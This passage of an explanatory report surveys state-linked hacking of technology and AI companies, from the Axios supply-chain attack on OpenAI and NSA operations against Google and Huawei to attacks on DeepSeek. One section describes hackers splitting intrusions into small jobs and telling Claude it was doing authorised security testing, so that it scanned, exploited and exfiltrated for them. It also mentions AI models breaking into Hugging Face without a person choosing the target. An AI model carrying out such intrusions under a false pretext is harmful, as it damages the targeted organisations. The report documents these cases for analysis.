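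OpenAI therefore treated the certificate as stolen. It published new versions of the apps, signed with a new certificate, and told Mac users to install them by 8 May 2026, when it would revoke the old certificate. Revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Until then, OpenAI blocked further notarisation with the old certificate, so Macs would reject newly signed malware unless the user overrode the warning.

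### Why North Korea, and why Axios?

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea. The back door was a newer version of one the group had used before. Both versions sent the same unusual identifying text to the hackers' server and put further malware in the same folders. Google also traced a connection between the server and a machine seen in the group's earlier operations, which ran a VPN to hide where traffic came from.

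These clues support each other, and CrowdStrike also blames a North Korean group, which it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA. But Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, used the word "suspected" when he spoke to The Hacker News (2026).

Hackers linked to North Korea added malware to Axios, a very widely used programming library. OpenAI was one of the organisations that installed the compromised library, but the hackers were probably not targeting it specifically. The security company Huntress found signs of the malware on 135 machines, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

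Google describes UNC1069 as financially motivated, and the group is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. That motive does not rule out North Korean state sponsorship, because the government uses hacking and fraud to raise funds. SecurityWeek says the access could also have been useful for spying, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the group used it that way.

Other hackers attacked the AI industry's suppliers at around the same time. CAIS, an American AI safety organisation, reported that hackers had stolen and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentioned North Korea in connection with one of the largest attacks in this wave, but that does not mean North Korea carried out the Mercor theft. The public auction suggests that criminals were responsible, since a spy agency would normally keep such a theft quiet.

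### Claude as the hackers' tool

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its AI programming agent. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation against roughly 30 organisations by a group it called GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

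Anthropic did not name any of the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the technology companies included another AI developer. The hackers had accounts and misused the service Anthropic offers to customers, so they did not need to break into Anthropic itself.

The hackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each break-in into small jobs for Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Many of these jobs look harmless on their own, because security companies do the same things when customers hire them to test the customers' defences. The hackers told Claude that it was doing this kind of testing.

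In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target's systems, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack, and Claude used the code to get in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work across the campaign. People still decided whom to attack, when to use stolen logins in sensitive systems and what data to take.

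The hackers had Claude search one technology company's databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic does not say what the information was about. It also found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams, which would fit a larger organisation with separate units for breaking in and for spying.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anyone counting the victims had to check them too, and Anthropic's "handful" includes only the break-ins that its own investigation validated.

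### Doubts about Anthropic's report

Several security specialists were unimpressed. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained, according to CyberScoop, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the hackers' server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, an organisation could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked it. FireEye had published such indicators for Sunburst.

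Beaumont also objected that the hackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic had said much the same, but argued that having an AI coordinate ordinary tools with so little supervision was new. Experts were divided over that claim, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt" in a post quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

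Anthropic had some interest in making Claude look powerful, and it recommended using AI for defence in the same report. It also first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". But a company gains little from admitting that foreign spies used its product to break into government agencies.

Two later cases make Anthropic's claim about Claude's autonomy in 2025 easier to believe, though neither proves it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a person choosing the target. In December, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies' networks, including ones used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that story, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool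 in CIA, FBI breaches*.

The attribution is harder to assess because Anthropic published no evidence for its "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack, complained that the report lacked even an "attribution hint". Anthropic may well have had good evidence, since it could see the hackers' accounts and instructions and may have had help from the authorities.

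Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be looser wording, but the same report warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, as the Hugging Face case had already suggested. Anthropic has not said how much it relied on the scale of the 2025 campaign to identify a state, but any such reasoning would now be weaker.

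### Stolen software for drones

Anthropic also describes a group of hackers who used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European targets. It says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft. One of the hackers spoke Russian, and the targets fit the interests of Russian intelligence.

The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, the code and tools programmers need to build on it. They spent several days reverse-engineering it and learned how the system was designed, which hardware it used, who supplied the parts and what the maker planned to release next. Anthropic noticed that the hackers were particularly interested in AI vision software.

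This account of stolen AI-related technology is much clearer than anything public about state hackers at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the stolen software, which helps a drone interpret what its camera sees, would be useful in Russia's war against Ukraine and would not help anyone build a rival to ChatGPT or Claude.

Anthropic did not name the company that made the vision system. Anthropic could watch the hackers use Claude, so it had better evidence of their methods and interests than an outsider would have, but it is less certain who employed them.

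### CrowdStrike's figures on China

Security companies also publish aggregate figures, which can include victims who have never spoken publicly. According to CrowdStrike (2026), hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike concluded that AI was "likely a high-value target", because China wants to become self-sufficient in important technologies.

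The technology sector here includes makers of hardware and chips, IT services companies and software companies. CrowdStrike did not identify the victims, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). The 58 per cent could therefore include many attacks on AI developers or none.

Some of the hackers may not have been after technology. The group SUNRISE PANDA targeted companies' mail systems in East and Southeast Asia, which might have given it access to government messages. CrowdStrike also says that Chinese groups want to reach technology companies' customers, as the Cloud Hopper hackers did.

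CrowdStrike was less cautious in its press release, headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The release describes no specific theft of AI technology. It also says that a password-spraying campaign by another group, MURKY PANDA, "impacted" more than 340 American organisations, whereas CrowdStrike's blog says only that the group attacked that many. Password spraying can fail, so the figure may include organisations that the group did not breach.

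CrowdStrike also attributes 47 per cent of state-sponsored operations against the sector to a North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. This doesn't contradict the first figure, because it counts only operations in which a person was typing commands. The group gets its members hired for remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the North Korean government. An AI developer that hired one of them would give a foreign state access without a break-in.

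CrowdStrike's view that China is the main source of spying on technology companies deserves weight, because the firm sees its customers' networks and has investigated many of these groups for years. It infers the hackers' aims partly from Chinese policy. Adam Meyers, who runs its work on hacking groups, told Reuters that both the leading AI developers and smaller, specialised ones were at risk. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the report as "vilification and smears".

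### Other cases in 2026

Proofpoint reported another campaign that used an AI developer's name. In February 2026, hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. From July, they also posed as former US officials and invited experts to join a made-up policy panel or help with a Senate report. Later messages contained malware or tried to capture passwords (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

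Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China, based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, all of whom worked on subjects such as AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes its AI policy, not to steal technology. There is no suggestion that they had broken into Anthropic, and they needed only an employee's name for the approach.

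A limited search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no break-in that year at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta or the French developer Mistral that anyone had attributed to a government. The search did not cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which has also been attacked. Even a complete search could miss many break-ins, since victims may keep one quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, or not notice it for months.

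## What have Western agencies been reported to do to technology companies?

Chinese technology companies also report break-ins, which Chinese officials usually blame on the United States. But the best evidence of what Western agencies have done to technology companies comes from the many secret US National Security Agency (NSA) documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, gave journalists in 2013. Some concern an operation against Google and Yahoo, and others concern one against Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment.

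### The cables between data centres

Google and Yahoo kept users' data in data centres on four continents, partly so that a fault at one centre would not destroy it. Each company had to keep its centres synchronised, and Yahoo sometimes transferred whole email archives between them. The companies sent this traffic through fibre-optic cables they had bought or leased for their own use, which they had reason to think were safe.

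In October 2013, the Washington Post revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the cables linking Yahoo's and Google's data centers, in an operation called MUSCULAR. Equipo Nizkor republished the article as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). A sketch on an NSA slide shows why the agencies wanted these cables. Google encrypted traffic between users and its network, but removed the encryption at a point marked on the sketch with a smiley face, so the traffic was unencrypted inside the network.

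The documents describe the collection in some detail:

1. The agencies copied everything that passed through the cables at points outside the United States.
2. GCHQ put the copy in a temporary store that could hold three to five days of traffic.
3. NSA software decoded the special formats that the two companies used internally.
4. Filters selected the data the agencies wanted and discarded the rest, such as the web pages that Google copies for its search engine.
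5. The NSA sent the selected records to its headquarters.

In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, this collection produced 181,280,466 new records. Some showed only who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text, sound or video. The figure counts records, not people or mailboxes. The Post's phrase "hundreds of millions of user accounts" referred to accounts from which the agencies could collect data, not accounts they had read.

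According to the documents, MUSCULAR produced important leads about hostile foreign governments. The agencies wanted customers' messages, as did the hackers who used Microsoft's stolen key, and nothing in the Post's article suggests that the agencies were after source code or other technology.

Nobody has publicly explained how the agencies reached the cables. Barton Gellman, who co-wrote the article, told PBS that the reporters did not know where or exactly how the agencies did it. The reporters relied on the NSA's own description and on the fact that the agency had data that existed only inside the companies' private networks.

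### What the agencies and companies answered

A reporter asked General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, about the Post's story before either of them had read it. Alexander replied that the NSA did "not have access to Google servers, Yahoo servers". A passage quoted by Reason points out that the Post had described tapping the cables between data centres, not entering servers. Alexander's denial and the article could therefore both be true.

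The next day, NSA (2013) said that recent articles had misstated facts and drawn wrong conclusions, and that the agency obeyed the law. GCHQ declined to comment, according to Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks*. Google and Yahoo both said they had not given the government access. Google's David Drummond, who had announced the Aurora break-in, said the company was "outraged".

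Part of the anger was about the law. The NSA could already use a programme called PRISM to make both companies hand over data that matched court-approved search terms. Collecting internet traffic on MUSCULAR's scale would have been illegal inside the United States, but looser rules applied abroad, where the surveillance court had no authority. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that the agencies were using the looser rules to get around the domestic limits.

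Google had begun hurrying to encrypt the links between its data centres before the Post contacted it. Anyone tapping the cables would then need the keys to read the data.

### The operation against Huawei

In March 2014 The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei. The agency "pried its way into the servers" at the company's headquarters, according to Sanger and Perlroth (2014), in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*. The operation, called Shotgiant, began in 2009. ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* lists what the NSA reportedly obtained:

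- executives' email, including that of the founder, Ren Zhengfei
- source code for various products
- information on 1,400 customers

One aim was to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, according to a 2010 document cited by SecurityWeek. American officials had long feared that Huawei would build back doors into its equipment for Chinese spies. The NSA also worried that the widespread use of Huawei's equipment would help China intercept communications, according to a passage quoted by emptywheel (2014).

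HeraldNet reports that the NSA also hoped to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba. The source code would have been useful for this in the same way as the code later stolen from F5, and the agency could have used the customer information to choose targets.

The New York Times published a document in which the NSA set out its plan to create back doors into Huawei's networks, so the public can check that part of the story. Readers must rely on the newspaper's description of other documents for the claim that the NSA succeeded. Der Spiegel's account adds some support, but both reports relied on Snowden's material.

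Huawei said it disagreed with "all activities that threaten the security of networks". The press reports on Shotgiant do not mention the NSA finding proof that Huawei was spying for China. Techdirt's *Leak Shows NSA Breached Huawei's Internal Servers, Grabbed Executive Emails* argued that the agency should publish any such proof.

### Is spying on companies different from stealing for them?

The US government says it spies on foreign companies for national security and does not pass their secrets to American companies to help them compete. A January 2014 presidential directive allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American businesses a commercial advantage. The NSA said in its 2013 statement that all its work starts with a request from a part of the government.

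This promise limits how agencies may use secrets stolen from a company but does not bar the theft itself. The NSA could copy Huawei's source code to look for back doors, or to spy on Huawei's customers, without breaking the promise. Giving the code to Cisco, Huawei's American competitor, would break it. The press reports on Shotgiant contain no allegation that the NSA did this.

Techdirt replied that Cisco would probably benefit anyway. Both the NSA and Cisco would like the world to buy less from Huawei, and an operation against Huawei can help bring that about even if Cisco receives no files. According to Jefferson Public Radio's (2014) summary of Der Spiegel's report, the NSA's other Chinese targets included the trade ministry and banks. Information about a trade ministry could help American negotiators get better terms for whole industries, an economic benefit even if no company received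 any secrets.

The distinction is still real, because a company that receives a rival's designs can copy its products. But outsiders can seldom check whether this has happened, since investigators may be able to tell which files left a network but not who read them afterwards. The victim loses the same code in either case, and may reasonably see little difference.

### Leaked documents compared with victims' investigations

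The attribution of MUSCULAR and Shotgiant is stronger than that of almost any break-in blamed on China or Russia, because Snowden's documents are the agencies' own records. In most of the other cases, the victim knows a good deal about what the hackers did but has to infer who they were from clues such as malware and working hours.

The agencies' internal slides are weaker evidence of what happened at the victim companies, because staff write them partly to impress their superiors and may exaggerate. Neither Google nor Huawei has published logs that would confirm what the agencies took. Google may have had no logs of MUSCULAR to check, since copying traffic from a cable need not involve logging in to anything.

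Snowden's documents also stop in 2013, before AI developers were an obvious target. Public information about what Western agencies may have done since then comes mostly from Chinese accusations, which resemble the American ones in their methods and weaknesses. China used to be mainly the accused party, but in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, Chen, Lee and colleagues describe a series of Chinese accusations against the United States and its allies over about two years.

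### Two break-ins reported by China's emergency team

On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, said it had dealt with two American attacks meant to steal commercial secrets (Global Times' *CNCERT handles two US cyberattacks targeting major Chinese tech firm, institution* (2024)). It published longer reports on both a month later.

One victim was an institute that designs and researches advanced materials. On 19 August 2024, the hackers used a flaw in its electronic document management system, according to CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025). They then moved to the server that managed software upgrades and used it to send malware to more than 270 machines (Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025)). The SolarWinds hackers also hid malware in updates, but they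 did it at the supplier, so the malware reached thousands of organisations.

The other victim was a large company in "intelligent energy and digital information". SC Media's *China accuses US of cyberespionage against tech firms* reports that the attacks dated back to May 2023, that the hackers took large amounts of trade secrets, and that the US State Department had not acknowledged the accusation.

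CNCERT gave a fairly specific account of how the hackers got into the institute, but it blamed only a "suspected" US intelligence agency that it did not name, as CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks* noted. The Global Times left "suspected" out of its opening sentence and used it only further down. CNCERT did not name the victims either, so nobody outside China can ask them what happened.

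The break-ins probably took place, since the reported method is common and the details are precise. The United States could plausibly have been responsible, but this is unproven. Even if CNCERT is right, the thefts would not show that the United States had broken its promise not to spy for commercial gain, because advanced materials also have military uses.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a cheap and capable model. On 27 January it restricted new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but did not say what kind they were or who was behind them, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025).

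Most of the activity that Chinese security companies described consisted of denial-of-service attacks, which send a service so much traffic that it cannot respond to its real users. Such an attack can make a chatbot unavailable for days, but it does not give the attacker access to files. Password guessing is an attempt to break in, because a correct guess gives the attacker access to an account.

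The security company ANY.RUN compiled a timeline of the attacks from Chinese reports. Each method makes it difficult to trace the attacker by internet address:

| Method | First reported | How it works | What an American address would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected flood | Early January | The attacker forges requests so that other servers send their replies to the victim | Where one of those servers is |
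| Flood through proxies | 22 January | Relays pass on large numbers of web requests | Where a relay is |
| Password guessing | Late January | A program tries one password after another | Where the last machine in the chain is |
| Botnets | 30 January | Infected devices send traffic on command | Where an infected device is |

An expert told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that all the recorded addresses were American, according to Yeni Şafak. But the security company XLab found American addresses among thousands of others (Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025)), and Novyny.LIVE's *China accuses US hackers of cyberattacks on DeepSeek* reports that some of the traffic came from Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. The expert may have meant only the password guessing. The BBC could not verify the claim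 about American addresses, according to its report in Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025).

The Chinese companies published some technical evidence. NSFOCUS recorded the times and target addresses of three floods between 25 and 27 January. When DeepSeek moved its service to a new address, the attackers quickly followed. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* cites this as a sign of a professional team. XLab identified two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, and Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) examined samples of their malware.

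This evidence clearly shows that the floods happened but does little to connect them to a government. XLab thought the attackers had hired the botnets, which it compared to "professional hitmen" (Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*). If so, the skill that NSFOCUS noticed may have been the botnet operators', and anyone willing to pay could have hired them.

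Only the password guessing might have been espionage. CCTV, citing the security company QAX, said the aim was to understand how DeepSeek works (South China Morning Post's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025)). A spy would not have needed to steal R1's weights, because DeepSeek let anyone download them. An employee's account might have revealed how the company trained the model, while a customer's would mostly have contained that customer's chats. The Chinese reports describe attempts to guess passwords but no successful login.

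In the same week, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing users' chats and keys for its service was exposed on the internet. ANY.RUN thought the exposure was probably unrelated to the attacks.

### NightEagle and the claims of 2026

The most detailed Chinese claim about spying on AI companies concerns a group called NightEagle. QiAnXin, which also trades as QAX and runs XLab, described the group at a conference in Malaysia in July 2025. It had been active since 2023, and its targets included Chinese chipmakers, AI companies and quantum technology firms. The group sought email, source code and backups, according to *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT* (Cimpanu, 2025).

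NightEagle read the email by breaking into Microsoft Exchange servers that its victims ran themselves. It obtained a server's machine key, a secret used to check that data sent to the server is genuine. With that key, the hackers could make the server accept and run a malicious package, and then read anyone's mailbox. QiAnXin suspected that they had used a previously unknown flaw, but Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had found none. The Russian security company Kaspersky concluded in *GhostContainer backdoor*, a study of malware it links to the group, that the hackers had probably used a known flaw in the case it investigated.

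QiAnXin placed the group in North America because it worked only from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time. Cimpanu reports that the researchers thought this pointed to the West Coast, but the group's workday would then have started at 5 or 6 a.m. local time. In summer, those hours are 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in both Washington and Toronto. QiAnXin did not formally accuse any country.

In August 2026 an unnamed expert told the Global Times that the group NightEagle had begun targeting organisations that use large language models after China's AI industry began growing rapidly. The expert said the group was especially interested in AI for aerospace and had stolen email from one victim for nearly a year (Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*). The article does not name any AI developer as a victim.

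A month later, Kaspersky reported finding NightEagle in Russian companies too. A Western agency would have reason to spy on both countries, but others might as well. No other researchers have confirmed the link to North America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Hacking group ‘NightEagle’ targeting China’s high-tech sector expands operations to Russia*. There is good evidence that the break-ins happened, since a Chinese and a Russian company both investigated the group.

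Also in September 2026, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used the models against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

The American accusations against Chinese AI developers that month were about distillation, not break-ins. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek and five other companies of training their models on the outputs of American models, sometimes using proxies to hide where the questions came from. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US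 claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

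## What did the intruders look for, and what did they get?

The Chinese AI companies in the September 2026 advisory had collected answers that American models gave to anyone with an account. Hackers inside a company's network can copy things that customers never see. The table compares ten intrusions. Its last column gives the best kind of evidence for what the hackers took, which may differ from the evidence for who they were. A dash means the account comes from someone other than the victim.

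| Intrusion and state accused | What the hackers wanted | What they are known or reported to have got | Not reached, according to the victim | Still unknown | Best evidence of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (China) | Activists' mail; reportedly also login code and surveillance orders | Unspecified intellectual property; limited details of two accounts | The text of the activists' emails | Whether they copied the login code or saw the orders | Company statement |
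| Huawei, from 2009 (United States) | Signs of links to China's military; ways to spy through Huawei's equipment | Executives' email, source code, customer information | – | How the NSA used the code | Leaked documents |
| Google and Yahoo cables, 2013 (United States, Britain) | Messages of foreign intelligence targets | About 181 million records in 30 days | – | How the agencies tapped the cables | Leaked documents |
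| Yahoo, 2014 (Russia) | Mail of journalists, officials and staff at other internet companies | User data, login cookie code, access to at least 6,500 accounts | – | How much mail they read | Indictment |
| Microsoft's code, 2020 (Russia) | Passwords and keys left in code | Parts of the code for Azure, Intune and Exchange | Customer data, live systems, most source code | Why they chose those parts | Company statement |
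| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 (China) | Officials' mail | Mail from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Services other than email | How they got the key, and whether they took others | Official inquiry |
| Microsoft's own mail, 2023–24 (Russia) | At first, what Microsoft knew about them | Emails, including customers' passwords; access to some source code | Customer-facing systems that Microsoft hosts | Which code they saw, and whether they copied it | Company statement |
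| F5, 2025 (unnamed state) | Probably flaws in BIG-IP | Parts of BIG-IP's code, reports of unfixed flaws, some customers' settings | Customer database, financial records, the code of F5's NGINX web server | How they got in, and whether they have used the code | Company statement |
| Drone software maker, reported in 2026 (Russia) | AI vision software | A complete software development kit | – | The maker's name | Company statement, from Anthropic |
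| OpenAI, 2023 (none) | Unknown | Details of AI designs from a staff forum | Systems that house and build its AI, according to unnamed sources | Who the hacker was | Press report from unnamed sources |

Only the theft of email using Microsoft's signing key led to an official inquiry, and half the entries depend on a company's own statement. The "not reached" column is the least reliable, because a company that reports "no evidence of access" may later find some as its investigation continues, as Microsoft did for its source code in early 2024.

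### Five kinds of target

Most of the hackers wanted several things, so the counts below overlap. The counts include aims known only from unnamed sources, such as the search for surveillance orders at Google.

| Kind of target | Cases out of ten | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' mail and data | 7 | Usually the goal itself |
| Source code | 7 | Mostly a way to find passwords, forge logins or look for flaws |
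| Keys and login systems | 5 | A way to reach something else |
| What the victim knew about the intruders | 2 | Protecting other operations |
| Designs and research | 2 | Probably the goal itself |

Spies steal signing keys for the access they give, and a single key can replace thousands of separate password thefts. At Yahoo and in the 2023 Microsoft case, intruders used forged logins to get into mailboxes. The keys stolen from RSA in 2011 apparently helped hackers attack a defence contractor. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that CISA thought the group behind the 2023 intrusion knew a great deal about how organisations manage logins. But Russian hackers have gone after login systems too, so the interest in them probably reflects how cloud services work more than one group's habits.

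The intruders more often sought customers' mail. At least 391 of the 503 personal accounts in the 2023 case were in the United States, and the 22 organisations included three think tanks. The board believes that the hackers prioritised valuable information that would soon be out of date, a description that fits the mail of officials preparing for a trip to Beijing. Mail can also help intruders gain further access, as it did when Midnight Blizzard found passwords in Microsoft's correspondence with its customers.

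F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) describes the stolen customer information as mainly internal notes about dealings with customers, some of them useful for troubleshooting and fixing bugs. A note about a bank's faulty login page might be more useful to a hacker choosing the next target than the bank's address or payment record.

The count for information about the intruders themselves includes only Google in 2009 and Microsoft in 2023–24, and the report about Google remains unconfirmed. The designs and research came from the drone software maker and OpenAI. The drone software maker's material had an obvious military use, but nobody outside OpenAI knows why the hacker wanted OpenAI's.

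### Commercial theft or spying?

The main text of the board's report describes a group that studied login code and forged tokens to read the mail of chosen people. Politicians and companies often describe Chinese hacking instead as the theft of technology for business, and a footnote in the report gives that impression too. The footnote, which cites the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the Aurora hackers broke into companies "to steal their trade secrets" and that the campaign drew attention to hacking as a tool of industrial espionage.

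Some of the stolen material would have been of little use to a competitor, which weakens the commercial explanation. A company that wanted to copy Exchange would need most of its code, but according to Microsoft, the hackers took only a small part of it in 2020. That part might be enough for someone looking for passwords or studying how logins work. F5's competitors would likewise have had little use for a list of unfixed flaws in F5's equipment.

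The other cases are mostly similar. In the Microsoft case, hackers used the company's key to take diplomats' email. In the Yahoo case, they took email from journalists and officials. One of the Yahoo hackers also made money, but from card numbers and spam, not Yahoo's technology. Nothing in the reports on Huawei suggests that its code went to an American company.

The commercial explanation is stronger for Cloud Hopper, which is not in the table. US prosecutors accused those hackers of stealing intellectual property from companies in many industries, and the victims included a medical equipment maker, which would hold little diplomatic information. Aurora may also have had a commercial motive, since its targets included a chemical company.

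Commercial use is not the best explanation for any of the nine state-attributed intrusions in the table. This finding cannot be generalized to all hacking, because the table consists mostly of companies whose products or services give access to other people's secrets. A list of aircraft makers and drug companies might look very different. Commercial use is also harder to detect. Investigators can find evidence of a stolen mailbox in the logs, but a stolen design may not appear in a foreign product until years later, if at all, and its makers can then say they had the same idea. Some technology, such as vision software for drones, has both military and commercial uses.

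### What is stolen source code worth?

Microsoft played down the loss when it disclosed that the SolarWinds hackers had seen its source code. Microsoft (2020) said it follows an "inner source" approach, in which staff can read code across the company, much as volunteers do in an open source project. The company wrote that its engineers design products on the assumption that attackers already know the code, "so viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk." It added that the account the hackers used could not change anything.

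Inner source lets employees but not the public read the code, so Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) was wrong to report this as meaning that Microsoft's code was open source. *Microsoft Affirms Solorigate Attackers Saw Azure, Intune and Exchange Source Code*, in the trade magazine Redmondmag, gave a narrower basis for Microsoft's position, reporting that the company saw little risk because its rules keep passwords out of code. Those rules would address the hackers' apparent search for passwords, but not the danger that they might find a flaw in the code.

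Microsoft's broader position has respectable precedents. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, and that only the key has to stay secret. The Linux operating system runs a large share of the world's servers even though anyone can read its code. Hackers can also find flaws without source code. Storm-0558 may have found the flaw in Microsoft's mail system by trial and error, and the board reports that the group had researched Microsoft's technology in test tenants.

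The way the Russian hackers returned is another argument for Microsoft's side. Three years after taking some of Azure's login code, they got back into Microsoft by guessing a password. They would have had less reason to guess if the code had shown them an easy way in. They may have been saving a better method for a harder target, but there is no public sign of one.

CISA took the opposite view when hackers stole F5's code. Its emergency directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), warned that the code could give them "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software". The directive mentions static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis means reading the code, manually or with a program, without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the software and watching what it does. Source code helps with dynamic analysis too, because the hackers can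 build a version that reports exactly where in the code a fault occurred.

CISA also mentioned logical flaws, which are especially hard to find from outside. The missing key check in Microsoft's mail system was one such flaw. These flaws don't make a program crash, so testing it with random input doesn't reveal them. Someone who reads the code can see that a line is missing, and might have found Microsoft's flaw much sooner than Storm-0558 did.

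The comparison with Linux also has a weakness. Outside researchers can read public code and report many of the flaws they find, but they still can't read Microsoft's code after thieves have stolen it. Microsoft's employees, who wrote the code, partly make up for this by reading each other's work. Microsoft's 2025 warning to investors about leaked source code is mild evidence against its earlier position.

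Microsoft and CISA may both be right about different things. Microsoft was saying that it does not rely on secrecy to keep its products safe, and CISA was saying that a thief with the code can work faster. Even a well-designed product can contain flaws that are easier to find with the code, though how much easier depends on the company. An expert quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* said that many software makers, including security companies, do rely on keeping their code secret. A theft removes one of their defences.

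The forged Yahoo login cookies are the clearest documented case in which stolen code helped with a later attack. The hackers learned from the code how to make the cookies and got the secret values that went into them from the stolen data, so they did not need to discover a flaw.

Evidence that hackers used stolen code to find a new flaw is much weaker. Unit 42 warned that the F5 theft could lead to "rapid exploitation of vulnerabilities". A week after announcing the breach, F5 had no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws described in the stolen reports. By then, customers had downloaded the updated software 24,000 times.

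In September 2026 F5 fixed a zero-day flaw that attackers were already exploiting in BIG-IP's access control software. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a buffer overflow, like the hypothetical one involving an overlong username. It affects only equipment set up to issue OAuth access tokens to other programs. More than 15,000 installations of the software were reachable from the internet, though not all had this setup.

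There is no public evidence that this flaw is connected to the theft. A connection is possible, because the hackers had parts of BIG-IP's code, and two of the affected branches of the software, 17.1 and 17.5, were already in use in October 2025. The attacks also came to light less than a year after F5 announced the breach. But F5 has not published which parts the hackers took, later updates could have introduced the flaw, and people found zero-days in network equipment long before this theft. Stronger evidence would be an attack by the same group, or notes on its servers containing excerpts of F5's code.

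The code most valuable to a spy is therefore probably code that controls logins, contains passwords or comes with reports of unfixed flaws. Code from a random part of a large product is worth less, though AI agents that can search a whole repository may be raising its value.

### AI designs and model weights

The best-known loss at a leading AI developer is still the theft of discussions from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported that the hacker was not believed to have obtained any training data, algorithms, results or customer data. But the design details the hacker copied may have explained some of those algorithms.

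As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state hacker stealing a leading AI developer's secret model weights.

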